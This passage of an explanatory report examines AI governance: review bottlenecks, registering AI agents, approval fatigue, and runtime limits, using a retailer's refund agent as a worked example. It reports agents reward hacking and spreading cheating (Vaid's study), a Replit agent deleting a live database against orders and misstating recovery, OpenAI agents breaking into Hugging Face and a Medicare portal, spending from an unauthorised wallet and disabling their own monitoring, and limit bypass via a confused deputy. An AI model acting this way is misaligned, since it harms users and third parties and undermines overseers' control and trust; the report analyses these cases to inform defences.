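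Other companies report similar strain. Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) describes a report by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, in which teams complained of pressure on reviews. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the number of code changes Spotify merged each month more than doubled, and the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases.

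All these figures are about code, while an AI committee reviews AI systems. But the same tools make those systems easier to build. If a developer can build a customer assistant in a day instead of a month, the committee will have more of them to review.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Companies may want to add approvals when failures follow a surge in AI use. A dispute about Amazon shows that outsiders can find it hard to tell whether AI caused the failures, or even whether the company added an approval.

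In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, including an outage of about six hours when shoppers couldn't check out. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the previous year. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the newspaper saw two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the website.

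The Financial Times also reported a new rule that would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026) includes both this report and Amazon's denial. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as fact and doesn't mention the denial.

Amazon disputes most of the story. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also says it introduced no new approval requirement for engineers working with AI, and that the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

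The two accounts are partly compatible. Staff may have listed AI as a suspected factor and dropped it when they learned more, or someone may have removed it because Amazon was urging its engineers to use AI tools. Nobody outside the company can tell which happened without the incident records.

If Amazon's account is right, requiring sign-off for AI-written code wouldn't have caught the fault, because AI didn't write the code. A rule for AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer had said where the advice came from. A senior engineer might then have noticed that the wiki was out of date. A technical limit on how far one change can spread would have reduced the damage even if nobody noticed, without adding to senior engineers' review queues.

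Amazon adds human checks in some cases. It began requiring peer review for access to live systems after an earlier incident at its cloud business, which it attributes to misconfigured access controls.

### Pressure to skip the queue

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second". One developer DORA interviewed for its 2025 report said stakeholders now expected more work in less time because of AI, and worried about a hard deadline from leadership. Work also stalled more often in Faros's 2026 data, where 26% more unfinished tasks had gone at least a week without activity, though reviews may not have been the cause.

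In EY's March 2026 poll of technology leaders, 85% said their company puts speed first. The leaders polled also reported that 52% of department-level AI projects lacked formal approval, but the poll doesn't show that putting speed first was the cause.

When some AI projects skip a company's approval process, the company may not notice how overloaded the process is. Suppose a company starts 20 AI projects a week and can review 10. If 52% of them skip review, 9.6 a week reach the committee and a decision takes two and a half weeks on average, which is slow but looks manageable. If the company then requires every project to be reviewed, the backlog grows by 10 a week, and teams soon have even more reason to skip review. A company that wants to get rid of shadow AI should therefore shorten its reviews, or exempt low-risk projects, before it tightens the rule.

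### Does good governance speed up releases?

Advocates of AI governance often argue that it makes companies faster. The best support for this comes from DORA's 2019 survey, in which respondents with a clear process for approving changes were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. This finding is partly circular, because DORA's idea of a clear process includes being confident of getting approval in good time. People who get quick approvals will report that confidence, and they will also release faster.

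In DORA's 2025 survey, AI use was more strongly linked with throughput in organisations with a "clear and communicated AI stance", though DORA was less certain of this than of its other results on clear rules. The measure covers whether staff know which tools they may use and whether the organisation expects and supports AI use, so a company whose managers encourage AI use would score well too. It does not cover how strict the rules are.

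Clarity could plausibly help by making developers less hesitant to use AI. Developers told DORA that they often didn't know their organisation's position on AI, and one had put off trying it because they weren't sure how colleagues and managers would react. A one-page list of permitted tools could remove that hesitation with very little effort, and it might also stop bolder colleagues from pasting customer data into a chatbot.

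Reviews are a different matter, because they always take time. A review speeds up delivery overall only if it prevents enough repair work:

Time added by the review < chance of a fault × chance that the review finds it × repair time saved

If one release in ten has a serious fault, reviewers find half of these faults, and each early discovery saves 30 working days of repairs, then review saves an average of 1.5 working days per release. This is three times as long as a half-day check takes, but a two-week queue delays the release by ten working days, more than six times what the review saves.

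A company may still want the two-week review for a system that could injure someone or unlawfully refuse people credit, because the calculation includes only staff time, not harm to customers. But it should then defend the review as a safety measure and accept that it slows the release. The refund assistant doesn't need a two-week review for every change. Software can test it on the 200 refund questions in minutes, and the legal manager needs to review only changes to the refund rules, the data it uses or the actions it can take.

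## Registering and approving AI agents before they are deployed

Suppose the retailer now lets its refund assistant pay refunds as well as explain the rules. The assistant is now an AI agent because it acts through other software. It can read order histories, send up to €100 back to a customer's card and keep notes on past conversations. It can also send requests to an agent that checks whether the warehouse has received a parcel, and to an agent in the finance department that can pay out up to €500. The assistant's error about sale goods, which previously misled shoppers, can now also cost the retailer money before anyone reads the conversation.

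### Changes that arrive without a release

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes a voluntary guide for companies that use agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists an agent's main components, which include its model, instructions, memory, tools and access controls. At the retailer, any of these can change after the legal manager has approved the agent:

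| What changes | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Someone in IT raises the refund limit from €100 to €500 | One mistake can cost five times as much |
| Tools | The payment supplier adds a function for issuing store credit | The agent can give money away in a way nobody reviewed |
| Instructions | A manager adds "settle complaints quickly" | The agent pays doubtful claims |
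| Memory | The agent saves a note that sale goods are returnable | The error carries over into later conversations |

None of these changes needs a new software release, so an approval process that covers only releases would miss all four. IMDA recommends that companies define in advance which changes trigger a review, and match the depth of the review to the risk. A model update or a change in the agent's autonomy may need a full review, while a small change to its instructions may need only a light one.

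That division is sensible for most changes, but it could be wrong for the manager's three words, which look like a small edit but might cost the retailer more than a new model would. The agent's memory is even harder to handle, because it can change with every conversation without anyone deciding to change it. The retailer would probably notice a bad note in that memory only from the refunds that followed.

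### What one entry should describe

Before the retailer can approve its agents, it has to decide what to list. Suppose it uses one language model to run six agents, which together do four tasks and hold nine sets of *credentials*, the accounts and keys that give software access to other systems.

| Each entry describes | Number of entries | What the list is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
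| A model | 1 | Finding everything that a supplier's fault affects | Only some of the agents can move money |
| An agent | 6 | Naming an owner and a purpose | Running copies with different memories, and helper agents that it starts |
| A set of credentials | 9 | Seeing what software can reach, and cutting it off | What the access is for, and which agent used a shared account |
| A task | 4 | Judging who could be harmed | Which agent does each step, and with what permissions |

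The retailer could truthfully report one, four, six or nine AI systems, so a claim that it has "registered 90% of its AI" means little unless the retailer also explains what it counted.

The count is larger if it includes every running copy of an agent. On a busy day, the retailer might run 300 copies of the refund agent, each in a different conversation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends giving each running copy its own identity and a named owner. Without separate identities, an investigator may not be able to tell which copy made a bad payment. If the refund and finance agents share an account, the investigator may not even be able to tell which type of agent made it.

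Nobody could review 300 forms a day, but that isn't necessary because the copies start with the same instructions and permissions. Software can log the copies. For human approval, the most useful unit is probably one agent doing one task with one set of permissions, with the model and credentials recorded as details. If the finance department starts using the refund agent to settle suppliers' invoices, that use needs a new entry, even though the software is the same. Under this approach, the IRS's audit tool, which had one entry for three uses, would have had three entries.

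### The survey of unknown agents

The most direct figures on unregistered agents come from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good practice in computer security. In January 2026 it surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The alliance's own analysts interpreted the data.

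Sixty-eight percent of respondents reported high confidence in their view of their organisation's agents, but 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. At least 50% of respondents must therefore have both reported high confidence and found an unknown agent (68 + 82 − 100 = 50).

This may not be the contradiction that the alliance takes it for, because a company that searches thoroughly will find hidden agents and will also have some reason for confidence. The headline of the alliance's announcement, that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, goes further than the survey answers. Respondents reported agents they had already found, and the survey can't show how many remain.

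The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Developer-made workflows and purchased software with built-in automation came next, at 40% each. An employee can set up an agent in several of these places without buying anything.

In the survey, 65% of respondents also reported at least one incident related to an AI agent in the past year. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, 61% of the organisations with incidents had data exposed, 43% had operations disrupted and 35% lost money. As shares of all respondents, that is about 40%, 28% and 23%.

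These numbers are hard to interpret because the alliance doesn't explain in its announcement how it recruited respondents or what it counted as an incident. People whose companies have had trouble with agents may be more likely to answer such a survey. The alliance's term, "AI agent-related incidents", could include an agent deleting a file by mistake. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) uses the narrower term "security incidents" for the same 65%. According to the announcement, no respondent reported zero material business impact, so respondents may have counted only events that did damage.

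Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, published the same month and paid for by a different vendor, Zenity, found that 47% had had a security incident involving an agent. The 18-point gap suggests that the result depends heavily on who responds and how the question is worded. Respondents may also disagree about what an agent is. In a survey connected with the vendor Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance noted that companies' counts of their agents showed confusion about the definition.

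Many agents also seem to lack a defined owner. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that only 15% of respondents in the Zenity survey said more than three-quarters of their agents had one.

### How an agent registry works

Some companies now keep the list in software instead of on forms. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. One central system should issue the identities and track their permissions. IMDA cites Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Alibaba Cloud's Agent ID Guard as examples of company identity systems that now cover agents.

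At the retailer, registration could work like this:

1. A developer requests an identity for the refund agent and enters its owner, its task and an expiry date.
2. The registry issues credentials that open the order database and the refund function, and nothing else.
3. The payment system records every refund under the agent's identity.
4. On the expiry date the credentials stop working, unless the owner renews them.

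The fourth step matters because companies often don't retire agents properly. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of organisations reviewed agents' permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired agents fully. If the retailer creates five agents a month and needs each one for six months, after two years it will have created 120 agents and will be using 30. Without expiry dates, the other 90 may still have access to its systems.

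This kind of registry automatically includes every agent that gets its identity there. To find the rest, the company has to search for traces of them, for example in lists of service accounts, access keys and scheduled scripts. Some agents will leave few traces:

- An agent that runs under an employee's own login looks like the employee in the logs.
- A helper agent may share the identity of the agent that started it. If someone shuts down the first agent, the helper may keep running.
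- A customer's own shopping agent may write to the refund assistant. Reid and colleagues report that such agents are starting to appear as users of companies' services, and the retailer can't register them.

A company can estimate how many agents its registry is missing by comparing it with an independent scan. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems struggle when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or when agents start other agents. A registry limits what an agent can reach and helps people trace what it did, but a correctly registered agent can still wrongly refund sale goods.

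### Why approving agents one at a time can fail

A reviewer may approve two agents for good reasons and still miss what they can do together. Suppose a customer demands a €400 refund. The refund agent may pay only €100, so it asks the finance agent, which may pay up to €500. The finance agent treats the request as legitimate and sends the money. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, but the refund agent has in effect bypassed its limit. Security specialists call this a *confused deputy*. Reid and colleagues consider agents built on language models especially prone to it, because developers generally don't train the models to question the authority behind a request.

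Agents can also work against each other, even when each does its job. In an example from IMDA, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The customer is then promised a refund that the company doesn't pay.

Adding a second agent to check the first helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If the retailer investigates only when its refund agent and its checker disagree, it could miss more than half of the cases where both are wrong.

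Agents can also come to accept an error as fact. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment, the AI Village, in which several companies' models shared a chat and a file system. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A review of any one of these agents could easily have missed the problem, because it arose from the file they shared.

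Such failures may still be uncommon in companies. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in insurance, finance and online retail, and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another. The main exceptions were coding tools that start their own helper agents, and office agents that interact through shared documents and calendars.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, directly measured one kind of group behaviour. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. The agents got programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that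 produced the answer the test expected.

In most experiments the agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. The following results all come from the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before any teammate's work was visible | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
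| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

A company that tested this model without teammates would have seen little cheating, and would have had about a 23% chance of seeing none in 20 test runs (0.93²⁰). The same model cheated almost every time once it saw a teammate get away with it.

Vaid traced the 33% cheating rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone got that sentence, 44% cheated. This is a good reason to review even small edits to an agent's instructions before approving them.

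The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for approval gates. The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. If the reviewer also checks those agents' work, it will probably reject most of their cheats too, and the company will mainly lose time. A company that checks only a sample could let many of them through. Deleting rejected work from the record might help, but Vaid has not tested that.

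Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 20% if it had not.

Cheating did not always carry over to a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that had seen an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting each task with a clean memory may therefore be an easy precaution.

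These percentages don't apply to companies, because every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. One model also made up 80% of the agents, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so choosing a supplier by reputation is not safe.

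The method does carry over. Suppose the retailer's software logs a complaint as "resolved" if the customer doesn't write again within a day, and all copies of the refund agent can read the log. An agent that pays every claim would score very well by this measure. Before launch, the retailer could run its agents together on several hundred invented complaints, plant one improper refund marked "resolved" in the log, and count how many agents start paying similar claims.

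### What official guidance recommends

IMDA's guide, which Singapore launched in January 2026 and revised in May, recommends much of this. It advises companies to test agents individually and together, in conditions close to real use, and then release them gradually. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

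In May, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). According to TechInformed, they recommend lists of approved tools, trusted registries for third-party components, and monitoring of everything an agent does, including its use of memory. They also advise starting with lower-risk tasks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

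Reid and colleagues' report followed in August. It was the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents interacting*. The report recommends giving each agent an identity and an owner, narrowing permissions whenever one agent passes work to another, using fixed formats for messages between agents, and testing the whole system. Companies can choose among these controls, which the researchers say could "in principle" address each failure.

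Little evidence yet shows whether following such guidance reduces incidents. IMDA's case studies mostly describe single deployments. The drug company MSD, for example, sends its least autonomous agents through a "lightweight governance pathway" and requires more review as autonomy rises, but the case study doesn't report how many faults either route found. A joint trial by Google and Singaporean agencies did find faults. One agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, often included personal details the application didn't need. This supports testing agents before release, since a form would probably not have revealed the problem, but it doesn't show how well the rest of the framework works. Vaid's results also support the advice to test agents together.

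Some agents may not fit an approval process. Reid and colleagues note that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. As a result, many agents never get beyond the experimental stage, or companies restrict them until their activities can be listed. One alternative is to review an agent's plans instead of the agent. Another is to treat the agent like an apprentice and extend its duties as evidence about its performance builds up, although a company can't hold an agent accountable as it could an employee.

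The retailer can still use an ordinary review for its refund agent if it removes the link to the finance agent and caps refunds at €100 per order. The legal manager can then read a complete list of what the agent can do. No form could list everything a general assistant could do with access to staff email, shared files and the payment system.

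## Approving and limiting what agents do while they run

The retailer's refund agent can now pay up to €100 per order and can't ask the finance agent for more. Within that cap, it can still refund a sale-price coat or pay the wrong customer. The retailer could therefore make the agent propose each refund and wait for a person to approve it before paying. This moves the approval gate from release into daily operation.

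### How many actions people can review

Having a person approve each action works for a few refunds a day but not for a large company's agents. Suppose a company has 500 agents, and each takes 200 actions a day, such as reading an order, sending a message or making a payment. Reviewing all 100,000 actions at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours a day, or about 35 people working eight-hour days.

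If software sends only 1% of the actions to people, the work falls to about 2.8 hours. If each action takes a more realistic minute, the total is about 17 hours, which three people could still manage.

The catch rate then depends on choosing the right 1%. If 100 of the 100,000 actions are dangerous, a random 1% will contain one of them on average. A rule that selects the largest payments would find more of the dangerous payments, but it would miss a message that reveals a customer's address to a stranger.

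### How carefully people approve requests

The best data on how people approve agents' actions come from programming. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Both articles promote a feature that replaces most requests with an automatic check, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

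As with gates before release, a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users approve requests carelessly. Users may be tired, but most requests are probably also for safe, routine commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so the same people can evidently be critical. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a safe plan if they prefer another approach, while a single command offers less to disagree with.

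Experienced users also let Claude Code run without asking more often than new users do. They do so in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, according to Anthropic figures in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. They also interrupt the agent more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. They seem to check fewer individual steps and instead step in when something looks wrong. This could be better supervision, but the data don't show how many of the interruptions stopped dangerous actions.

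To tell whether people approve requests because they are tired or because the requests are safe, researchers need requests that they know are dangerous. Anthropic ran such a planted-fault test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic check.

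| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. Together they would have caught only six more than the check alone.

Fatigue probably explains part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, testers who got through that many requests may have been approving them hastily from the start.

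The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. A developer protecting a live database would probably be more careful. But even five times the testers' catch rate would be only 68%, well below the automatic check's.

Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have chosen manual approval.

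### Letting software choose what people see

Anthropic's automatic check is a second AI model that compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so persuasive ones can't influence it.

In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

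These error rates come from programming, so applying them to the company with 100,000 daily actions gives only a rough estimate. If 100 of the actions are dangerous, the check would flag 83 of them and let the other 17 go ahead unreviewed. It would also flag about 400 harmless actions. One person could review all 483 flagged actions in a working day, at a minute each. About one in six would be dangerous, which gives the reviewer a good reason to stay alert.

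If the reviewer were as careless as Anthropic's testers, though, about 72 of the 83 flagged actions would also go ahead. The company should keep a flagged action blocked unless the reviewer gives a specific reason to release it. It should also plant a few dangerous requests each month to see whether reviewers still notice them.

Judging each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. If the refund agent sends ten refunds of €90 to the same card for ten different orders, each payment is within the limit, but the pattern suggests fraud. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company said it had added monitoring of an agent's full sequence of actions, according to Scientific American. Stephen Casper, a public policy researcher at Harvard, told the magazine that such monitoring should be standard.

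### What runtime controls can prevent

A *runtime control* is a limit or check that software enforces while a system is operating. One kind is an automatic check by an AI model, which can misjudge an action. A fixed limit requires no such judgement. For example, a payment system that rejects every refund above €100 will block a larger one whether the agent misread the order, was too eager to close a complaint, followed instructions that a fraudster hid in a message, or had some goal of its own.

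The next table applies six runtime controls to the refund agent.

| Control | At the retailer | What it prevents, whatever the agent's intentions | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can read orders and issue refunds, and nothing else | Reading staff salaries or changing prices | Misuse of the access it has, such as refunds on sale goods |
| Spending limits | €100 per order and €5,000 a day in total | One huge payment, or a very large loss in one day | Small wrong refunds that stay within the limits |
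| Separate test and live environments | Developers try out new versions on invented orders | Damage to real orders during a test | Faults that appear only with real customers |
| Reversible actions | Refunds wait 24 hours before payment, and the order database has a backup | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Harm that nobody can undo, such as revealing an address |
| Logging | A separate system records every action | Loss of the evidence needed to trace and repair an error | The error itself |
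| Off switch | A manager can cancel the agent's access at once | Further actions after someone uses it | Harm before anyone notices |

The daily spending limit matters because a cap per order doesn't limit the total. If 300 copies of the agent each pay ten refunds of €100, the retailer loses €300,000 in a day. The €5,000 limit would stop them after 50 payments, although it would also hold up honest customers' refunds until someone investigated.

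The same limit does not catch an error that loses money slowly. If the agent wrongly refunds ten €60 coats a day and total refunds stay under the limit, the retailer loses €18,000 in a month. To find that error, someone has to check a sample of refunds against the policy.

An off switch likewise depends on someone noticing the problem. The agent's attack on Hugging Face lasted for days, and OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Even a switch that works within a minute would have made little difference before OpenAI noticed.

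Logs need protection too. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that some OpenAI agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

### The deleted database at Replit

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Individual incidents can show which control was missing, but the catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without incident.

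In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. It then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and restored it.

Lemkin's instruction was sensible, but no software enforced it. Two runtime controls could have protected the live database. Separate environments would have limited the deletion to a test copy, and narrow permissions would have let the agent read the live database but not change it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

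A permission request might also have prevented the deletion, since an instruction to delete a database is easier to recognise than most dangerous commands. But Lemkin would have had to notice it among many routine requests. Reversibility was the control that limited the harm. Lemkin recovered the data, so the incident is closer to a near miss than to a serious failure.

To catch the problem at an approval gate before launch, a reviewer would have had to ask which databases the agent could change. Asking what the agent was for would probably not have been enough, because "helps build an application" accurately describes an agent that can also delete one.

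According to Anthropic's internal log, its staff had a similar near miss when an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. In another case, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that the automatic check caught the mismatch. A fixed rule that stops agents from granting administrator rights would have had the same effect without interpreting the request.

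### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of its agents' misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By mid-October it had described 19 incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most dated from May or June, and the company took months to find or report them.

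In one case, on 26 June, a model under test made a payment to complete its task, using a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. Cutting the test environment off from the internet would have helped, but a spending limit on OpenAI's own accounts would not have, because the money belonged to someone else. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

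In another case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model graded the agent's work but did not consistently mark this behaviour as a problem. In October a different grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. A company that uses one AI model to check another therefore needs to test the checker too, and should not let it replace fixed limits.

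These incidents mostly involved internal models during training or testing, some of which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. They are weak evidence of how often a retailer's agent would behave this way, but they show that an agent can stray from its assigned task even when no one has attacked it.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case involves Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with data on health spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

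| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into the site and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing old training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems | 83 |
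| 11 September | Government security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patients' records. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the deputy prime minister called the information "not particularly sensitive". The direct harm was therefore small. But the agent broke into a government computer system that nobody had asked it to enter, so the case is a serious hazard even if it doesn't count as a serious failure.

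An approval form would have described a harmless task, research on medical spending using public statistics. A list of permitted websites might not have worked either, because the site would have been an obvious choice for the list and the agent got in through its public reporting interface. Blocking live internet access and giving the agent a downloaded copy of the public data would have prevented the breach, but this would have required some setup work and the data would have been less current.

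Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all training and evaluation traffic of this kind. But no limit on the agent would have shortened the next 29 days, when OpenAI had recorded the incident but not yet told the Australian government. A simple procedure could have helped by naming a person who must contact the victim, setting a deadline and listing government contacts. Lightweight governance is well suited to this kind of task.

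The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", and found weaknesses in how government agencies shared information. It recommends that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. Australia also plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

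### The case against relying on limits

Runtime controls take more engineering time than a form does. Anthropic describes a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can work safely, as "high-maintenance". Someone has to configure it for each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. For the refund agent, developers would have to build the 24-hour delay, the daily limit and a realistic set of invented orders. A small retailer that buys its agent might have to accept whatever limits the supplier offers.

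People also remove limits that get in their way. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. A company can prevent this only if the approved agent remains useful enough under the limits that staff don't switch to an unapproved one.

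Limits also work only if someone has set them correctly. Suppose the retailer's six agents have ten safety settings each, and each setting has a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 60 settings is wrong (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). The retailer can reduce this risk by trying to break its own limits, for example by asking a test copy of the refund agent to pay €101. This test takes a few minutes and is much better evidence that the limit works than a ticked box on a checklist.

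It is also hard to say how much these controls reduce incidents. IBM's survey found fewer incidents at organisations with built-in controls, but it couldn't separate the effect of the controls from the effects of other differences between the companies. The reasons to expect a benefit come mainly from how the limits work and from incidents where they were missing.

The largest gap is that limits don't detect permitted actions that are unfair or unwise. Suppose the refund agent accepts 90% of valid claims written in fluent English but only 70% of equally valid claims with language mistakes. Each refund is under €100, the agent uses only the access it needs, and the log is complete. The retailer would find this unfair treatment only by comparing how the agent handles similar claims from different customers.
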